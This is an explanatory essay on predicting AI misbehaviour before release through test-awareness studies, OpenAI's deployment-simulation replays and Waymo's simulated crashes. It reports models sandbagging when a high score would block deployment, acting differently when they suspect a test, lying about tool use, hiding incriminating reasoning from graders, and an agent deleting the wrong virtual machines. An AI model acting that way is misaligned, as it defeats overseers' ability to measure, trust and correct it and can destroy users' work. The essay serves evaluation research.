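Other models behave in the opposite way. For *Linear Control of Test Awareness Reveals Differential Compliance in Reasoning Models*, Abdelnabi and Salem (2025) wrote 150 pairs of harmful requests that differed only in whether a named institution was real. One request asked for a forged transcript from Stanford University, and its twin asked for one from "Test University". They counted a request as carried out if the model filled in the document tool it had been given.

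They also trained a simple classifier on the models' internal activity to separate reasoning about tests from ordinary reasoning, and it was right 93–95% of the time. Editing the models' parameters along the direction the classifier had found raised or lowered how often the models reasoned about tests. In the model QwQ, for example, the edits could lower the share of such reasoning on one set of prompts from 17.7% to 0.8% or raise it to 57.9%. The next table shows the share of harmful requests that each model carried out.

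| Model | Institution | Unmodified | Awareness lowered | Awareness raised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| QwQ | real | 36.2% | 28.8% | 56.3% |
| QwQ | invented | 69.7% | 53.0% | 85.2% |
| Qwen3 | real | 20.1% | 41.8% | 22.2% |
| Qwen3 | invented | 37.5% | 68.0% | 42.2% |
| Distill-Qwen | real | 12.0% | 9.4% | 27.5% |
| Distill-Qwen | invented | 20.8% | 15.4% | 40.2% |

All three unmodified models complied far more often when the institution was invented. That may be reasonable, since a transcript from Test University can't be used to defraud an employer. But QwQ and Distill-Qwen also complied more when the edits raised their awareness and left the request unchanged. If these models treated a silent trial as unreal, it could make them look worse than they would be in use.

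Qwen3's results are harder to interpret. Lowering its test awareness roughly doubled its compliance, which suggests that reasoning about tests had made it comply less, but raising awareness also increased compliance slightly. The edit changed hundreds of rows of parameters, so it could also have affected other traits, such as a general readiness to refuse. Abdelnabi and Salem also saw no significant change in compliance on two other sets of prompts, where a language model judged long written answers.

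A model can reason about a test in different ways, which may explain part of the puzzle. *Not All Eval-Awareness is Equal* separated Qwen3's mentions of tests into those about ability ("the user is testing my ability to follow instructions") and those about limits ("the user is testing my boundaries"). The model complied 24 to 46 percentage points more often after mentioning a test of ability than after mentioning a test of limits. When the researchers started its reasoning with one of these kinds of mention, compliance moved in the expected direction for 10 of 11 openings. An edit that makes both kinds more frequent could therefore increase or reduce compliance, depending on which grows more.

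Making a test more realistic can reduce a model's awareness of being tested without editing the model. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) describes an auditing tool in which one AI model plays the user and supplies the results of the tested model's actions. Anthropic rewrote the tool's scenarios and added a filter for implausible messages. Claude models' stated awareness of being tested fell by a median of 47.3%, but rates of misbehaviour stayed broadly similar for most of the ten models tested.

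The test could easily have missed an effect of awareness, even though its result suggests there is little. If stated awareness fell from 40% to 21% of runs, and the model misbehaved 3 percentage points more often when it treated a case as real, the measured misconduct rate would rise by about 0.6 points by the formula above, or two transcripts in a set of 362. Greater realism also made the opportunities for misconduct less obvious, and some models missed them, which pushes the rate down.

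Shadow mode gives a system fewer clues that it is being tested than invented scenarios do, because the users, files and requests are real. The remaining clues come from actions that are never carried out.

### Concealment or sensitivity to context

Much of this evidence can be explained by a model responding to context, without hiding anything. A security trainer will write a fake phishing email for a staff exercise and refuse to write one for a fraudster, and neither decision is deceptive. This kind of sensitivity to context is enough to make the same-decision premise false. Strategic concealment would also require the model to behave well because it expects a test, to do so in order to secure some later result, and to behave differently if it didn't expect a test.

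One way to look for strategy is to change the model's incentives. OpenAI gave its model a set of questions and told it that a score above a certain threshold would block its deployment. In a second version, a score below the threshold would block it. During training, reasoning about the evaluation increased significantly only when a high score would block deployment. The released o3 deliberately underperformed in 10.8% of runs, up from 1.7% at the end of the training stage that OpenAI studied, and the company thinks the consequences for deployment were at least part of the reason. This is stronger evidence of strategy than a reaction to an invented university, though OpenAI had openly told the model how its score would affect deployment.

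It can be hard to tell why a model's behavior has improved. In a test of whether o3 would falsify a log, misconduct fell from 95.2% late in an earlier stage of training to 0.7% in the released model, and reasoning about graders fell from 54.9% to 2.7%. OpenAI couldn't yet tell whether the later training had taught the model to be honest or to stop writing about graders.

The newest models raise the same difficulty. Järviniemi and colleagues built 100 simulated hacking exercises and counted how often a model tried to deliver malicious code to someone outside the task. Mythos 5 did so in 60% of runs, the later Mythos 5.1 in 0.3%, and Opus 5.5 in none. Mythos 5 raised the possibility that it was in an alignment test in only 2% of runs, but the later models recognised this possibility far more often, so the researchers can't say how much of the improvement would carry over to real work. Anthropic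 and AISI disagree about whether training or awareness of being tested explains the improvement, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026).

The opposite error is possible with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. It tried to deliver the code in 32% of runs, but it stated in 89% of them that the results of its actions were fabricated, compared with 24% for the older GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra may behave better on the real internet, where it would have less reason to think the results were fabricated. An agent in shadow mode that noticed its blocked writes could conclude that nobody can get hurt and act less carefully, making the log of its decisions too pessimistic, or conclude that somebody is checking and act more carefully, making the log too optimistic.

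## A tested forecast: replaying real conversations with an unreleased language model

Before OpenAI releases a new chat model, it can have the model answer messages that real users sent to an older one. Nobody receives the answers, but researchers can count how many contain misbehaviour, then count again in real use after the release. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, call this deployment simulation and report how close its forecasts came to what happened in real use.

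The conversations are recordings, so this is an open-loop test but not quite shadow mode. Its advantage over the medical and driving cases is that a grader can judge from the text alone whether a reply is abusive or dishonest, without working out what would have happened next. The known-outcomes premise hardly matters as long as the forecast is about how often the model writes such replies, not the harm they do.

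### How the replay works

1. The researchers draw user messages at random from recent traffic and keep each conversation up to that message.
2. They remove the old model's reply and everything after it.
3. The unreleased model writes a new reply.
4. Another language model grades the reply for each known kind of misbehaviour, and an automated audit looks for kinds that nobody has listed yet.
5. The researchers freeze the grading instructions and record the share of bad replies as the forecast.
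6. After the release, they run the same graders on the new model's real replies and compare the rates.

The study covers about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026 with GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, including around 700,000 with GPT-5.4. All come from people who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models, and the sample excludes business accounts and conversations with attached files. For GPT-5.4, the researchers tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour. Eleven involve forbidden or harmful content, such as hate or help with violent crime, and most of the other nine involve dishonesty, such as making up a tool's result.

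Only the GPT-5.4 figures are forecasts in the ordinary sense, since the researchers calculated the earlier ones after the fact. They registered their GPT-5.4 predictions on 6 March 2026, then made the replay more realistic and registered new predictions on 20 April. The model was already in use by then, but the researchers didn't look at the real rates until 21 April.

The revision didn't improve every forecast, and it made the one for harassment less accurate. The estimate in OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026), published on 5 March, works out at 46.6 violations per 100,000 replies. The revised forecast was 36.5, and the real rate was 63.4.

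### How good the forecasts were

Williams and colleagues compared the simulation with OpenAI's usual hard-prompt tests on nine kinds of forbidden content. The hard prompts are real messages that had made earlier models misbehave. Over three releases, 13 of the 27 rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5. The simulation correctly predicted the direction of 12 of these changes (92%), and the hard prompts 7 (54%). Across all 27 rates, the simulation was right 20 times and the hard prompts 16 times.

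Three of the hard prompts' six misses concern extremism. Every model passed every extremism prompt, so those prompts couldn't predict the direction of a change. The misses still count, because a test that every model passes is a poor forecasting tool, but they make the simulation's lead (92% against 54%) look wider than it is for tests that still produce failures. Without extremism, the simulation got 9 of 10 large changes right and the hard prompts got 7. Only four of the 13 large changes belong to the blinded GPT-5.4 forecast. The simulation got all four right, and the hard prompts got two.

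The simulation also predicts the rates themselves. Across 60 pairs of forecast and real rates, the correlation on a logarithmic scale was 0.91, and OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median error of a factor of 1.5. But some kinds of misbehaviour are more than 100 times as common as others, so any forecast that gets their rough order right will correlate well. For GPT-5.4 alone, the published rates give a correlation of 0.88 for the simulation and 0.87 for assuming that GPT-5.2's rates would continue. The median error is about a factor of 1.5 for both.

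The next table shows three behaviours where the simulation did better than that assumption, then three where it did worse. "Calculator hacking" means the model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had done a search. All rates are per 100,000 replies.

| Behaviour | GPT-5.2, real | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
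| Needless requests for confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The team had registered the hypothesis that the simulation would beat last release's rates overall. It scored each forecast by how surprising the real count would be if the forecast were true. For a forecast rate $p$ and $K$ bad replies among $N$ real ones, the score is

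$$-\frac{1}{N}\left[K \log p + (N-K)\log(1-p)\right]$$

and lower is better. The simulation had the better score for 11 of the 20 behaviours, but its average was slightly worse, so the hypothesis found no support. Common behaviours dominate this average. The simulation's gain on lying about tools and its loss on fabricated facts nearly cancel out, and most of the remaining deficit comes from calculator hacking.

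Williams and colleagues point out that the simulation did better on the large changes, which matter most. Among behaviours whose rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, its estimate was closer to the actual rate than the last release's rate was in 8 of 11 cases, compared with 3 of 9 among the rest. Part of this pattern comes from how they divided the cases, because assuming no change is always wrong by a factor of at least 1.5 in the first group and by less than that in the second. A developer also can't tell before release which group a behaviour will fall into.

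The second registered hypothesis was that the simulation would predict rates better than the hard prompts would. It did for 6 of 9 kinds of content, with a p-value of 0.047. But the researchers had corrected a mistake in the hard-prompt estimates after seeing the outcomes, and they say this result should not count as confirmation.

### Where the errors came from

The forecast was furthest off for calculator hacking. It predicted a rate of 1.7, compared with GPT-5.2's real rate of 11.0, which suggested the problem was nearly solved. Instead, the real rate tripled to 35.2, about 21 times the forecast.

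Two things could cause such an error. The old conversations may differ from those that people have with the new model, or the replay may run the model under different conditions from the real service. To separate them, Williams and colleagues also replayed GPT-5.4 on its own conversations after the release. Write $r(5.4 \to 5.2)$ for the rate when GPT-5.4 answers conversations that people had with GPT-5.2, $r(5.4 \to 5.4)$ for the rate when it answers its own, and $r(5.4)$ for its rate in real use. Then

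$$\frac{r(5.4 \to 5.2)}{r(5.4)} = \frac{r(5.4 \to 5.2)}{r(5.4 \to 5.4)} \times \frac{r(5.4 \to 5.4)}{r(5.4)}$$

The left side is the full error. The first factor on the right is the error from using old conversations. The second is the error from the replay's surroundings, since the model and the conversations are the same in its numerator and denominator. The two errors can offset each other. If old conversations halve a rate and unrealistic surroundings double it, the forecast will be correct by chance.

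The largest errors came from differences between the replay environment and the real service. If the two had matched perfectly, the largest error for any behaviour would have been a factor of about 2.5. For calculator hacking, these differences must therefore account for a factor of at least 8. Williams and colleagues suspect that the main cause was the software that ran the model in the replay, which differed from the software behind ChatGPT. They have since changed the replay software.

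The same-decision premise fails here for an ordinary technical reason. Given the same conversation, the model wrote a different kind of reply, and it didn't need to suspect a test to do so. A team can easily check for this by replaying the model it already runs on that model's own recent traffic and comparing the result with what the model did. In the July 2026 system card for GPT-5.6, OpenAI reported such a check for GPT-5.5, with a median error of 1.2 for forbidden content and 1.5 for dishonesty and similar behaviour. Some of the errors in the second group were too large to be noise.

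### What one reply shows about the next situation

The same comparison also provides rare direct evidence on the same-situations premise. Real conversations with GPT-5.4 include its own earlier replies and users' responses to them. Replacing these conversations with ones from GPT-5.2's time changed no rate by more than a factor of about 2.5, so feedback, people's reactions and ordinary drift together had a moderate effect on these rates.

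That holds for ordinary chat, two similar models and the first three weeks after release. It also took a release to find out. The replay stops after one reply, so it can't show what users would have written next or how errors might build up from there. (The researchers tried simulating several turns in preliminary experiments and found no meaningful improvement.)

Emotional reliance, where a model encourages a harmful dependence on itself, should be the problem most likely to build up slowly over a conversation. GPT-5.4's real rate was 32.1 per 100,000, three times the forecast of 10.6. Changed conversations could explain most of that difference, but not all of it, given the limit of 2.5.

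Drift alone can make a forecast less accurate. For the typical behaviour, weekly rates varied more while a single model was in use than they changed from one model to the next, although the largest changes came with new models. OpenAI also adjusted the models' standing instructions during these periods, so not all of the variation comes from users. Williams and colleagues sampled old conversations from a long period, and now think the most recent ones would probably have worked better.

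### Whether a model could tell the replay from real use

A replayed conversation contains few signs of a test, because a real person wrote the messages. To measure this, Williams and colleagues gave complete transcripts to GPT-5.2 and asked it to classify each as real use or an evaluation. It labelled 5.12% of the replays and 5.38% of the real conversations as evaluations. For six groups of ordinary evaluations, the figure ranged from 98.9% to 100%. The classifier's reasoning suggests it relied on obvious clues, such as exam-style questions or a request to produce a file called solution.py. The real conversations it mislabelled often involved school assignments or users trying out what the model could do.

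The model's written reasoning is consistent with this. It mentioned graders or oversight in 0.076% of replays and 0.12% of real conversations, compared with 62% of runs in a set of tests for scheming.

These figures are good evidence that the replay resembles ordinary chat. They can't show how a model would behave once it gained real power to act, because it had no such power in either set of conversations. The two rates could match even if the model reacted to different conversations in each set, and they don't measure whether its replies are right. GPT-5.4's replays also started from real messages, but their estimate of the rate of calculator hacking was off by a factor of 21.

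### Agents with simulated tools

Coding agents are harder to replay because one session can involve hundreds of commands that read or change files, servers and databases. If an unreleased model ran them for real, it could cause the damage the test is meant to predict. Williams and colleagues therefore had a second language model simulate the tools by writing the response to each command.

They tested this on about 120,000 sessions in which OpenAI employees had used the company's coding agent, Codex. The simulator could draw on four aids: the original session, a copy of the code from that time, a database of past commands and their results, and read-only access to network services. They then gave a judge model a real and a simulated continuation of the same session and asked it to pick the real one. The judge picked the simulated one 11.6% of the time when the simulator had no aids and 49.5%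 of the time when it had all four, which is close to the 50% expected from guessing.

The judge can only assess whether a transcript looks plausible, though. Suppose the new agent tries to delete a storage folder that the old agent never touched. The simulator might respond that the folder is gone, that access is denied, or that a backup job is using it. All three responses look authentic, but at most one matches what the real server would have done, and the agent's next step depends on which one it gets. The response also can't show whether the folder held the only copy of a colleague's work.

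The simulator is most reliable when the new agent repeats the old one's commands, because the simulator can then return the recorded results. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that the original session helps less when the new model takes a very different path, but a new model is tested because it may behave differently. This is the overlap problem again, and the simulated results are guesses, like an outcome model's estimates for treatments that no doctor tried. If they included too few unexpected tool failures, the agent would look better behaved than it is, since such failures often lead to misbehaviour.

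Comparing rates of misbehaviour is therefore a better test than comparing appearances. When the researchers replayed GPT-5.4 on its own coding sessions, its rates roughly matched the real ones, "just about, within error bars" in OpenAI's words. Because the model was repeating its own work, this supports the simulator in cases where the replayed and original sessions follow similar paths.

One forecast has been checked against the behaviour of an agent that went on to act. The replay for GPT-5.6 Sol forecast more severe misbehaviour than GPT-5.5 had shown, meaning actions that a reasonable user would strongly object to. OpenAI saw a rise of similar size when its staff used the model. In one real session, the agent couldn't find three virtual machines that a user had asked it to delete, and wiped three others instead. The forecast was right, but the researchers weren't relying on an older model's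 record alone, because some of the replayed sessions came from staff use of a nearly finished version of the same model.

The most recent results are more favourable and harder to interpret. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a replay of 54,218 coding tasks with both Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra received 34 flags for severe misbehaviour and Sol 73. But Astra's reasoning showed awareness of being evaluated in 9.6% of its replays, compared with 2.8% for Sol and 0.76% in the original sessions, which came from a mixture of models.

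Because of that mixture, OpenAI considers the judge's score more informative about awareness than these percentages. The judge picked the simulated session 42.6% of the time. But that score measures whether a model can spot a fake when shown the real session beside it, whereas the 9.6% comes from what Astra itself wrote as it worked. When OpenAI excluded every task in which either model showed awareness, Astra still had about 57% fewer severe flags. Awareness is therefore less likely to be the whole explanation, though the remaining tasks may have offered fewer chances to misbehave.

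### What the method can miss

The clearest gap in this method is rare failures. OpenAI doesn't expect its experiments to measure anything that happens less than once in 200,000 messages. In a service that handles 100 million messages a day, a failure at that rate would occur 500 times a day. A replay of a million conversations has only about a 10% chance of containing a failure that happens once in ten million. Researchers could replay more of the conversations in which trouble is likely and correct for the uneven sample, but this helps only if some old conversation can trigger the failure.

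Past conversations may never call for a new ability. If a model can suddenly book flights or run for a week unattended, people will ask it for things they never asked its predecessor. World events, new connected tools and the school year also change what people ask. Williams and colleagues caution that their results on similar GPT-5 models don't show that the method would still work after a sudden jump in what a model can do.

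The automated audit has a short record too. The researchers established only after GPT-5.1 came out that the audit would have found calculator hacking beforehand, and that behaviour was fairly common. For GPT-5.4, an audit of real conversations found nothing new. The team calculated that it would probably have caught any new behaviour more common than about 3 in 100,000, assuming the audit never misses a behaviour that appears at least ten times in the sample.

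The results also depend on how well the graders detect bad replies. If a grader misses half of them in both the replay and real use, an otherwise accurate forecast will match the measured outcome, but both will be half the true rate. Many of the graders rely on the model's written reasoning to recognise dishonesty. OpenAI also used this reasoning to judge misbehaviour in the coding tasks, but found that Astra is less likely than Sol to write incriminating things in its reasoning. Some of the fall from 73 severe flags to 34 could therefore be due to the grader missing more misbehaviour.

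### Checks from outside

OpenAI's conversations are private, so outsiders can't repeat the main study. As a substitute, its researchers tried WildChat, a public collection of chats that people agreed to share in 2023 and 2024. They replayed 100,000 of these conversations for each of three GPT-5 models. The average error was a factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent private data. The WildChat replays also correctly predicted which of two models would have the higher rate of a given behaviour 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

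The replay also tests the same-situations premise, because its conversations are deliberately out of date. For ordinary chat, using conversations two or three years old made the forecasts only moderately worse. The premise mattered far more for agents. *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) reports forecast errors about 37 times larger for the six behaviours most closely tied to tools and long tasks than for the others. About two thirds of the WildChat conversations it used contain no more than two user messages, so they offer few opportunities for such behaviour to appear.

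Outside researchers usually can't read a model's reasoning either. Hiding it from the graders raised the average error for dishonesty and similar behaviour from 2.5 to 3.1, a difference that could be due to chance. Sheahan and Carroll also used WildChat to rank 15 models from four companies, with an OpenAI model as the judge. But they had no real-world rates for the other companies' models, so they couldn't check whether the ranking predicts how those models behave in use.

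No independent team appears to have replicated the forecasts. The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers want to predict how often AI models will fail* reported the results without checking them, and presented the 92% figure as covering all 20 kinds of misbehaviour. That figure covers only the nine kinds with hard-prompt tests, and the figure for all tracked behaviours is 84%.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) published a new set of forecasts and warned that the estimates were sometimes significantly biased. By the time OpenAI could have checked them, it had changed the replay so much that it considered a fair comparison infeasible. GPT-5.4 remains the only release for which it has published blinded chat forecasts alongside the rates later observed.

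## Study designs that connect silent observation to action

OpenAI could check its chat forecasts only because it then released the model to everyone. Developers can learn some of the same things earlier and at less risk by letting a system act under supervision, in alternate months, in a random share of cases, or in one town.

### Simulating what would have followed

In supervised driving, the software's decisions take effect and its own driving leads it into new situations, so these tests give direct evidence about the same-decision and same-situations premises. However, the record doesn't show what would have happened if the safety driver hadn't taken over.

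Schwall, Daniel and colleagues (2020), in *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data*, describe how the robotaxi company Waymo fills this gap. Its cars drove 6.1 million miles around Phoenix in 2019 with trained operators at the wheel. After each takeover, engineers worked out what would have happened without it:

1. The simulator starts from the car's position and speed just before the takeover and runs the same software on the recorded sensor data.
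2. It checks whether the simulated car would have overlapped with another road user's recorded path.
3. If so, a model of how people avoid collisions replaces that recorded path, because a real driver might have braked or swerved.
4. If the two still collide, the engineers estimate how severe the impact would have been.

More than 99.9% of takeovers led to no simulated contact. The paper lists 47 contacts, 18 actual and 29 simulated, in a total that includes another 65,000 miles driven with nobody at the wheel. Two of the 29 were real collisions that would have been worse without the takeover. Eight of the 47 were severe enough to set off an airbag in one of the vehicles, and five of those were simulated.

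The third step deals with the phantom collisions that Weber and colleagues describe, but it runs only when the second step finds an overlap, so the method can miss a crash in which another driver would have swerved into the simulated car in surprise. The model of human behaviour also gives only one response to each situation. Suppose a following driver would brake too late in 10% of cases. A simulator that models only a typical driver would find no collisions in 100 such takeovers, when about ten would be expected. Schwall and colleagues acknowledge that the method can err in both directions and suggest assigning probabilities to different responses.

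Waymo has checked parts of its simulator against reality. *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (Kusano, Beatty and colleagues, 2022) reports that before each new launch of driverless service, engineers repeat about 70 emergency scenarios on a test track with the same software. The simulator must produce at least as many collisions as the track does, and in most runs the simulated car must be level with the real one or ahead of it. The simulator also sets each software module's computing time near the slow end of what Waymo measures on the road, to guard against plans that are better only because the computer had more time.

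These checks cover the car but not how people around it react. The track targets are soft mannequins that don't brake or swerve in response to the car, so track tests can't check the model used in the third step. A simulator that produces too many collisions is also better suited to making a cautious release decision than to forecasting a crash rate.

Even the car's own behaviour can be hard to reproduce. *A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems* (Lambertenghi, Flores Valdez and Stocco, 2025) compared a small model car's driving on indoor tracks with several kinds of simulation. Driving varied less in pure simulation than in real runs, and some failures appeared in one kind of test but not in another. Differences in what the sensors picked up mattered more than differences in how the car moved. Waymo starts from real sensor data, which should help, but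 after a takeover the data come from the path the operator drove.

### Comparing the simulated crashes with later ones

Waymo's public safety data cover 271.3 million driverless miles through June 2026, with 79 crashes in which an airbag went off in any vehicle. The next table compares these crashes with the eight in the 2020 paper.

| Airbag-level crashes per million miles | 2020 paper, actual and simulated | Driverless, through June 2026 |
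|---|---|---|
| Crossing or turning vehicles | 0.82 | 0.04 |
| All other types | 0.49 | 0.25 |
| Total | 1.31 | 0.29 |

Chance alone is unlikely to explain the difference in the totals, since eight events are compatible with a true rate of roughly 0.6 to 2.6 per million miles. A change of city doesn't explain it either, because the driverless rate in Phoenix was 0.30. But Waymo had years to improve its software, and its service area grew.

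Most of the difference comes from crashes between crossing or turning vehicles, and four of the five such crashes in the earlier data were simulated. This is equally consistent with a simulator in which other drivers brake too little and with software that had improved at junctions. The two sources may also classify crashes slightly differently.

Minor contacts show the opposite pattern. *Interpreting Safety Outcomes* (Favaro, Victor and colleagues, 2023) reports 20 contacts of any kind in Waymo's first million driverless miles, compared with 7.7 per million in the 2020 paper. By then Waymo was operating in California as well as Arizona, so this comparison is confounded too. A proper test would require freezing one version of the software, publishing the simulated forecast, and then counting driverless crashes on the same streets.

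Waymo's published comparisons mostly test whether its cars crash less than people do, not whether its forecasts of their behaviour were accurate. A car can be much safer than a human driver even if its developer's forecast was wrong. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) summarises one of these comparisons, covering 56.7 million miles, in which crashes between vehicles at intersections showed the largest reduction.

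### Alternating silent and active periods

A driver warning system can first run silently and then sound its warnings for the same drivers, as in the Integrated Vehicle-Based Safety Systems (IVBSS) field tests in the United States. Researchers can measure how often the system would have warned each driver during the silent period, then observe how the driver responds to real warnings.

Logging warnings silently and later showing them to the same drivers tests the premise that drivers behave the same way once the system acts. If the silent log contains 20 warnings per 1,000 kilometres and drivers later receive only 14, they may have started to keep a longer distance or to signal more often. Using the same drivers in both periods also keeps the large differences between careful and careless people out of the comparison.

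With a single switch from silent to active, anything else that changes over time looks like an effect of the system. Suppose the warnings do nothing, but near misses fall from 10 to 9, 8 and 7 over four months because the days are getting longer. If the warnings are off in the first month and on in the second, they seem to prevent one near miss. If the order is off, on, on, off, the silent and active months both average 8.5 near misses because the steady trend cancels out.

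Drivers who learned from the warnings to keep their distance may keep doing so after the warnings are switched off for the last silent month, which would make the warnings look less useful than they were. A second group whose warnings stay off throughout would help to distinguish lasting habits from seasonal changes in driving. Penda Health's study had such a group, the half of its clinicians who never saw the alerts.

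Alternation works better for warnings than for full control, because someone who has let a car drive for months may be out of practice when the system is switched off. It also misses reactions that take years to develop or that begin only when most people have the system.

### Acting in a random share of cases

A developer can also have the system decide every case silently, then choose at random whether its decision or the human's takes effect. This gives real outcomes for the system's choices and, like randomised logging, prevents bias from hidden causes.

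If the random draw between shadow mode and action comes after the system has committed to a decision, the system can't know whether that decision will take effect. For single decisions, this means the system decides the same way in both conditions within the trial. An agent on a long task can find out from the result of its first action whether its decisions are taking effect, so this may hold for only one step.

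The unit of randomisation determines what else the trial can test. Randomising each decision yields many comparisons, but it hides compounding errors because the human and the system keep handing situations to each other. Randomising whole tasks can reveal those errors, since the system's earlier mistakes affect the situations it faces later. Randomising whole clinics or towns also shows how the people who work or live there react.

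Larger units cost precision, because cases within a clinic resemble each other. If $m$ is the number of cases per clinic and $\rho$ is the correlation between them, the effective sample shrinks by a factor of

$$1 + (m-1)\rho$$

With 30 clinics, 100 cases in each and a correlation of only 0.01, 3,000 cases carry about as much information as 1,500 independent ones.

### How many acted cases are enough

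Suppose a system has acted in $n$ independent cases without a failure. If its true failure rate were $p$, the chance of such a clean record would be $(1-p)^n$. Setting that chance to 5% gives the upper 95% limit on the failure rate:

$$p_{\max} = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

For 3,000 cases in which the system acted, the upper limit on the failure rate is 0.1%, which allows for up to 1,000 failures a month in a service that handles a million cases a month. Adding three million silent cases doesn't lower this limit unless researchers assume a connection between silent and acted failures.

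Waymo's early record shows that the absence of severe crashes can be weak evidence of safety. Schwall and colleagues found no crash, actual or simulated, in the two most severe classes, but they warn that such low counts can only put bounds on the crash rate. With zero crashes in 6.1 million miles, the upper bound is about 0.49 per million miles. Waymo's current benchmark for human drivers in Phoenix is 0.10 serious-injury crashes per million miles. If the two measures of severity are roughly comparable, Waymo would have needed about 30 million miles without a severe crash to show that its cars were no worse than human drivers. It has since driven 92 million miles in Phoenix, about three times that distance.

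Silent data can reduce the number of acted cases if the developer uses the log to find out where the system and the human disagree. Let $d$ be the share of cases in which they do. The system's failure rate is then

$$f = (1-d)\,f_{\text{agree}} + d\,f_{\text{disagree}}$$

The log already contains $d$ and $f_{\text{agree}}$, because when the human and the system agree, the human takes the action the system would have taken. Only measuring $f_{\text{disagree}}$ requires the system to act. If the human and the system disagree in 5% of cases, and the system acts in 150 of those without a failure, the upper limit on the failure rate in disagreements is about 2%. Disagreements therefore contribute at most about 5% of 2%, or 0.1%, to the overall failure rate. If the developer chose from all cases instead, the system would have to act in 3,000 of them to give the same limit on this part of the risk.

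This assumes that an action has the same result whoever takes it, and that the system disagrees with people as often after release as before. If its own actions lead it into stranger situations and the share of disagreements rises to 20%, the limit rises to 0.4%, even if each disagreement is no riskier than before. The 150 cases are also the hardest to justify, because a human would have done something else in every one.

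Another assumption is that the live failure rate will be at most some multiple of the silent one. If 300,000 silent cases contain no recognisable failure, the upper limit on the silent failure rate is 0.001%, and a multiple of 10 would put the live limit at 0.01%. Showing the live limit directly would take 30,000 acted cases without a failure. But the multiple has to come from earlier releases, and OpenAI's forecast for calculator hacking was too low by a factor of 21.

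For some failures, a silent case is nearly as good as an acted one. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues, 2025) works through an example from ISO 21448, a safety standard for driving functions. In the example, an emergency braking system must brake without cause no more often than human drivers cause rear-end collisions. If people caused one every 500,000 kilometres, the test cars would have to cover about 1.5 million kilometres without a false alarm. Engineers can recognise a decision to brake on a clear road without applying the brakes, so silent kilometres can count towards this total if the same-decision and same-situations premises hold. Silent kilometres can't show whether the system meets a limit on the collisions that such braking would cause.

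Betschinske and colleagues reviewed the known ways of reducing test driving and found gaps or other serious shortcomings in all of them. They also found that no alternative could fully replace field tests.

### Releasing a system in stages

In a staged release, developers start with a limited release and extend it step by step if the results are good. It is the only one of these designs that can eventually test all four premises at full scale.

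After a stage with no failures, the amount of harm possible in the next stage depends on how much larger that stage is. If the first stage had $n$ cases and the next has $m$, the expected number of failures in the next stage is at most about $3m/n$, with 95% confidence. Doubling the size allows for up to six expected failures and a tenfold increase allows for up to 30, whether the first stage had 300 cases or 300,000. The developer can stop at the first failure, but only if someone notices it quickly, and an error in a loan decision may take a year to appear.

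Waymo expanded this way. In early 2020 it was giving 1,000 to 2,000 rides a week in the Phoenix area, 5–10% of them with nobody at the wheel. Regulators also grant permission in steps. California's motor vehicle department approved an amended operating area on 21 November 2025, according to a Waymo filing with the state's utilities commission.

In *Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk*, Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues (2025) list Waymo's twelve release criteria. One is a predicted collision rate that combines real and simulated crashes and accounts for the planned fleet size. The researchers expect measurements after deployment to confirm the assessment made before it, but they publish no thresholds, so outsiders can't tell how large an error in the prediction would stop Waymo from expanding.

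Monitoring also needs something to compare the results with. If a hospital hides its alerts for a random 10% of patients, it can see how flagged patients do without them, though those patients lose any benefit the alerts provide. When software teams use later edits to judge an agent, GitHub advises them to record whether a person or an automated process made each one, because not every edit is evidence that the agent was wrong.

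EU Regulation 2022/1426, Europe's first framework for approving automated driving systems, makes this kind of monitoring part of vehicle approval. Eriksson (2026) argues in *A Laboratory on the Road* that the regulation's use of road tests and surveillance after sale removes the distinction between testing and deployment. He argues that the approval process never resolves the risks, that regulators keep adjusting both the rules and the technology once the cars are on the market, and that the public become subjects of an experiment.

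EU policy now calls the stage in between "commercial pre-deployment." The European Commission (2026) wrote that road tests usually need exemptions from national rules and separate approvals in each country. It was planning cross-border test areas to support this stage for highly automated vehicles.

Eriksson's description is hard to dispute, but some of the uncertainty can't be resolved before approval, whatever the method. Nobody can observe how a city's drivers respond to automated cars until the cars are there. His stronger criticism is that the people who share the road with the cars didn't agree to take part. They can reasonably demand that each stage be small, that someone independent count the failures, and that regulators be able to withdraw permission.

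Europe may not be able to detect and investigate crashes well enough to support a staged release. In *Europe is driving blind into the era of assisted driving*, Antonio Avenoso (2026), who heads the European Transport Safety Council, a road safety organisation, argues that monitoring has not kept up with the software. He is writing about cars that steer and overtake while a driver remains responsible. These cars fall under different rules, but a staged release depends on the same kind of monitoring.

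### What a small release may not reveal

One good objection to small releases is that a system used by few people doesn't cause the reactions that full use would. If 1% of cars run the same software and traffic mixes at random, only one encounter in 10,000 is between two of them, compared with one in four if 50% of cars run it. A navigation app used by 1% of a city's drivers won't fill the side street it recommends, however long the trial lasts.

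Developers can answer much of this by giving the app to nearly everyone in one town instead of 1% of drivers everywhere. The side street would then fill up, and local people would have time to adapt. Developers still couldn't learn from one town how a national lending market or a distant competitor would respond, and the town's residents would bear all the early risk.

The other objection is that good conduct at low stakes doesn't show how a system will behave at high stakes. An agent that has made 3,000 correct payments of under $100 may handle a payment of $1 million differently. The large payment may involve unfamiliar documents, attract fraudsters, or be the first opportunity worth taking for a model with its own aims.

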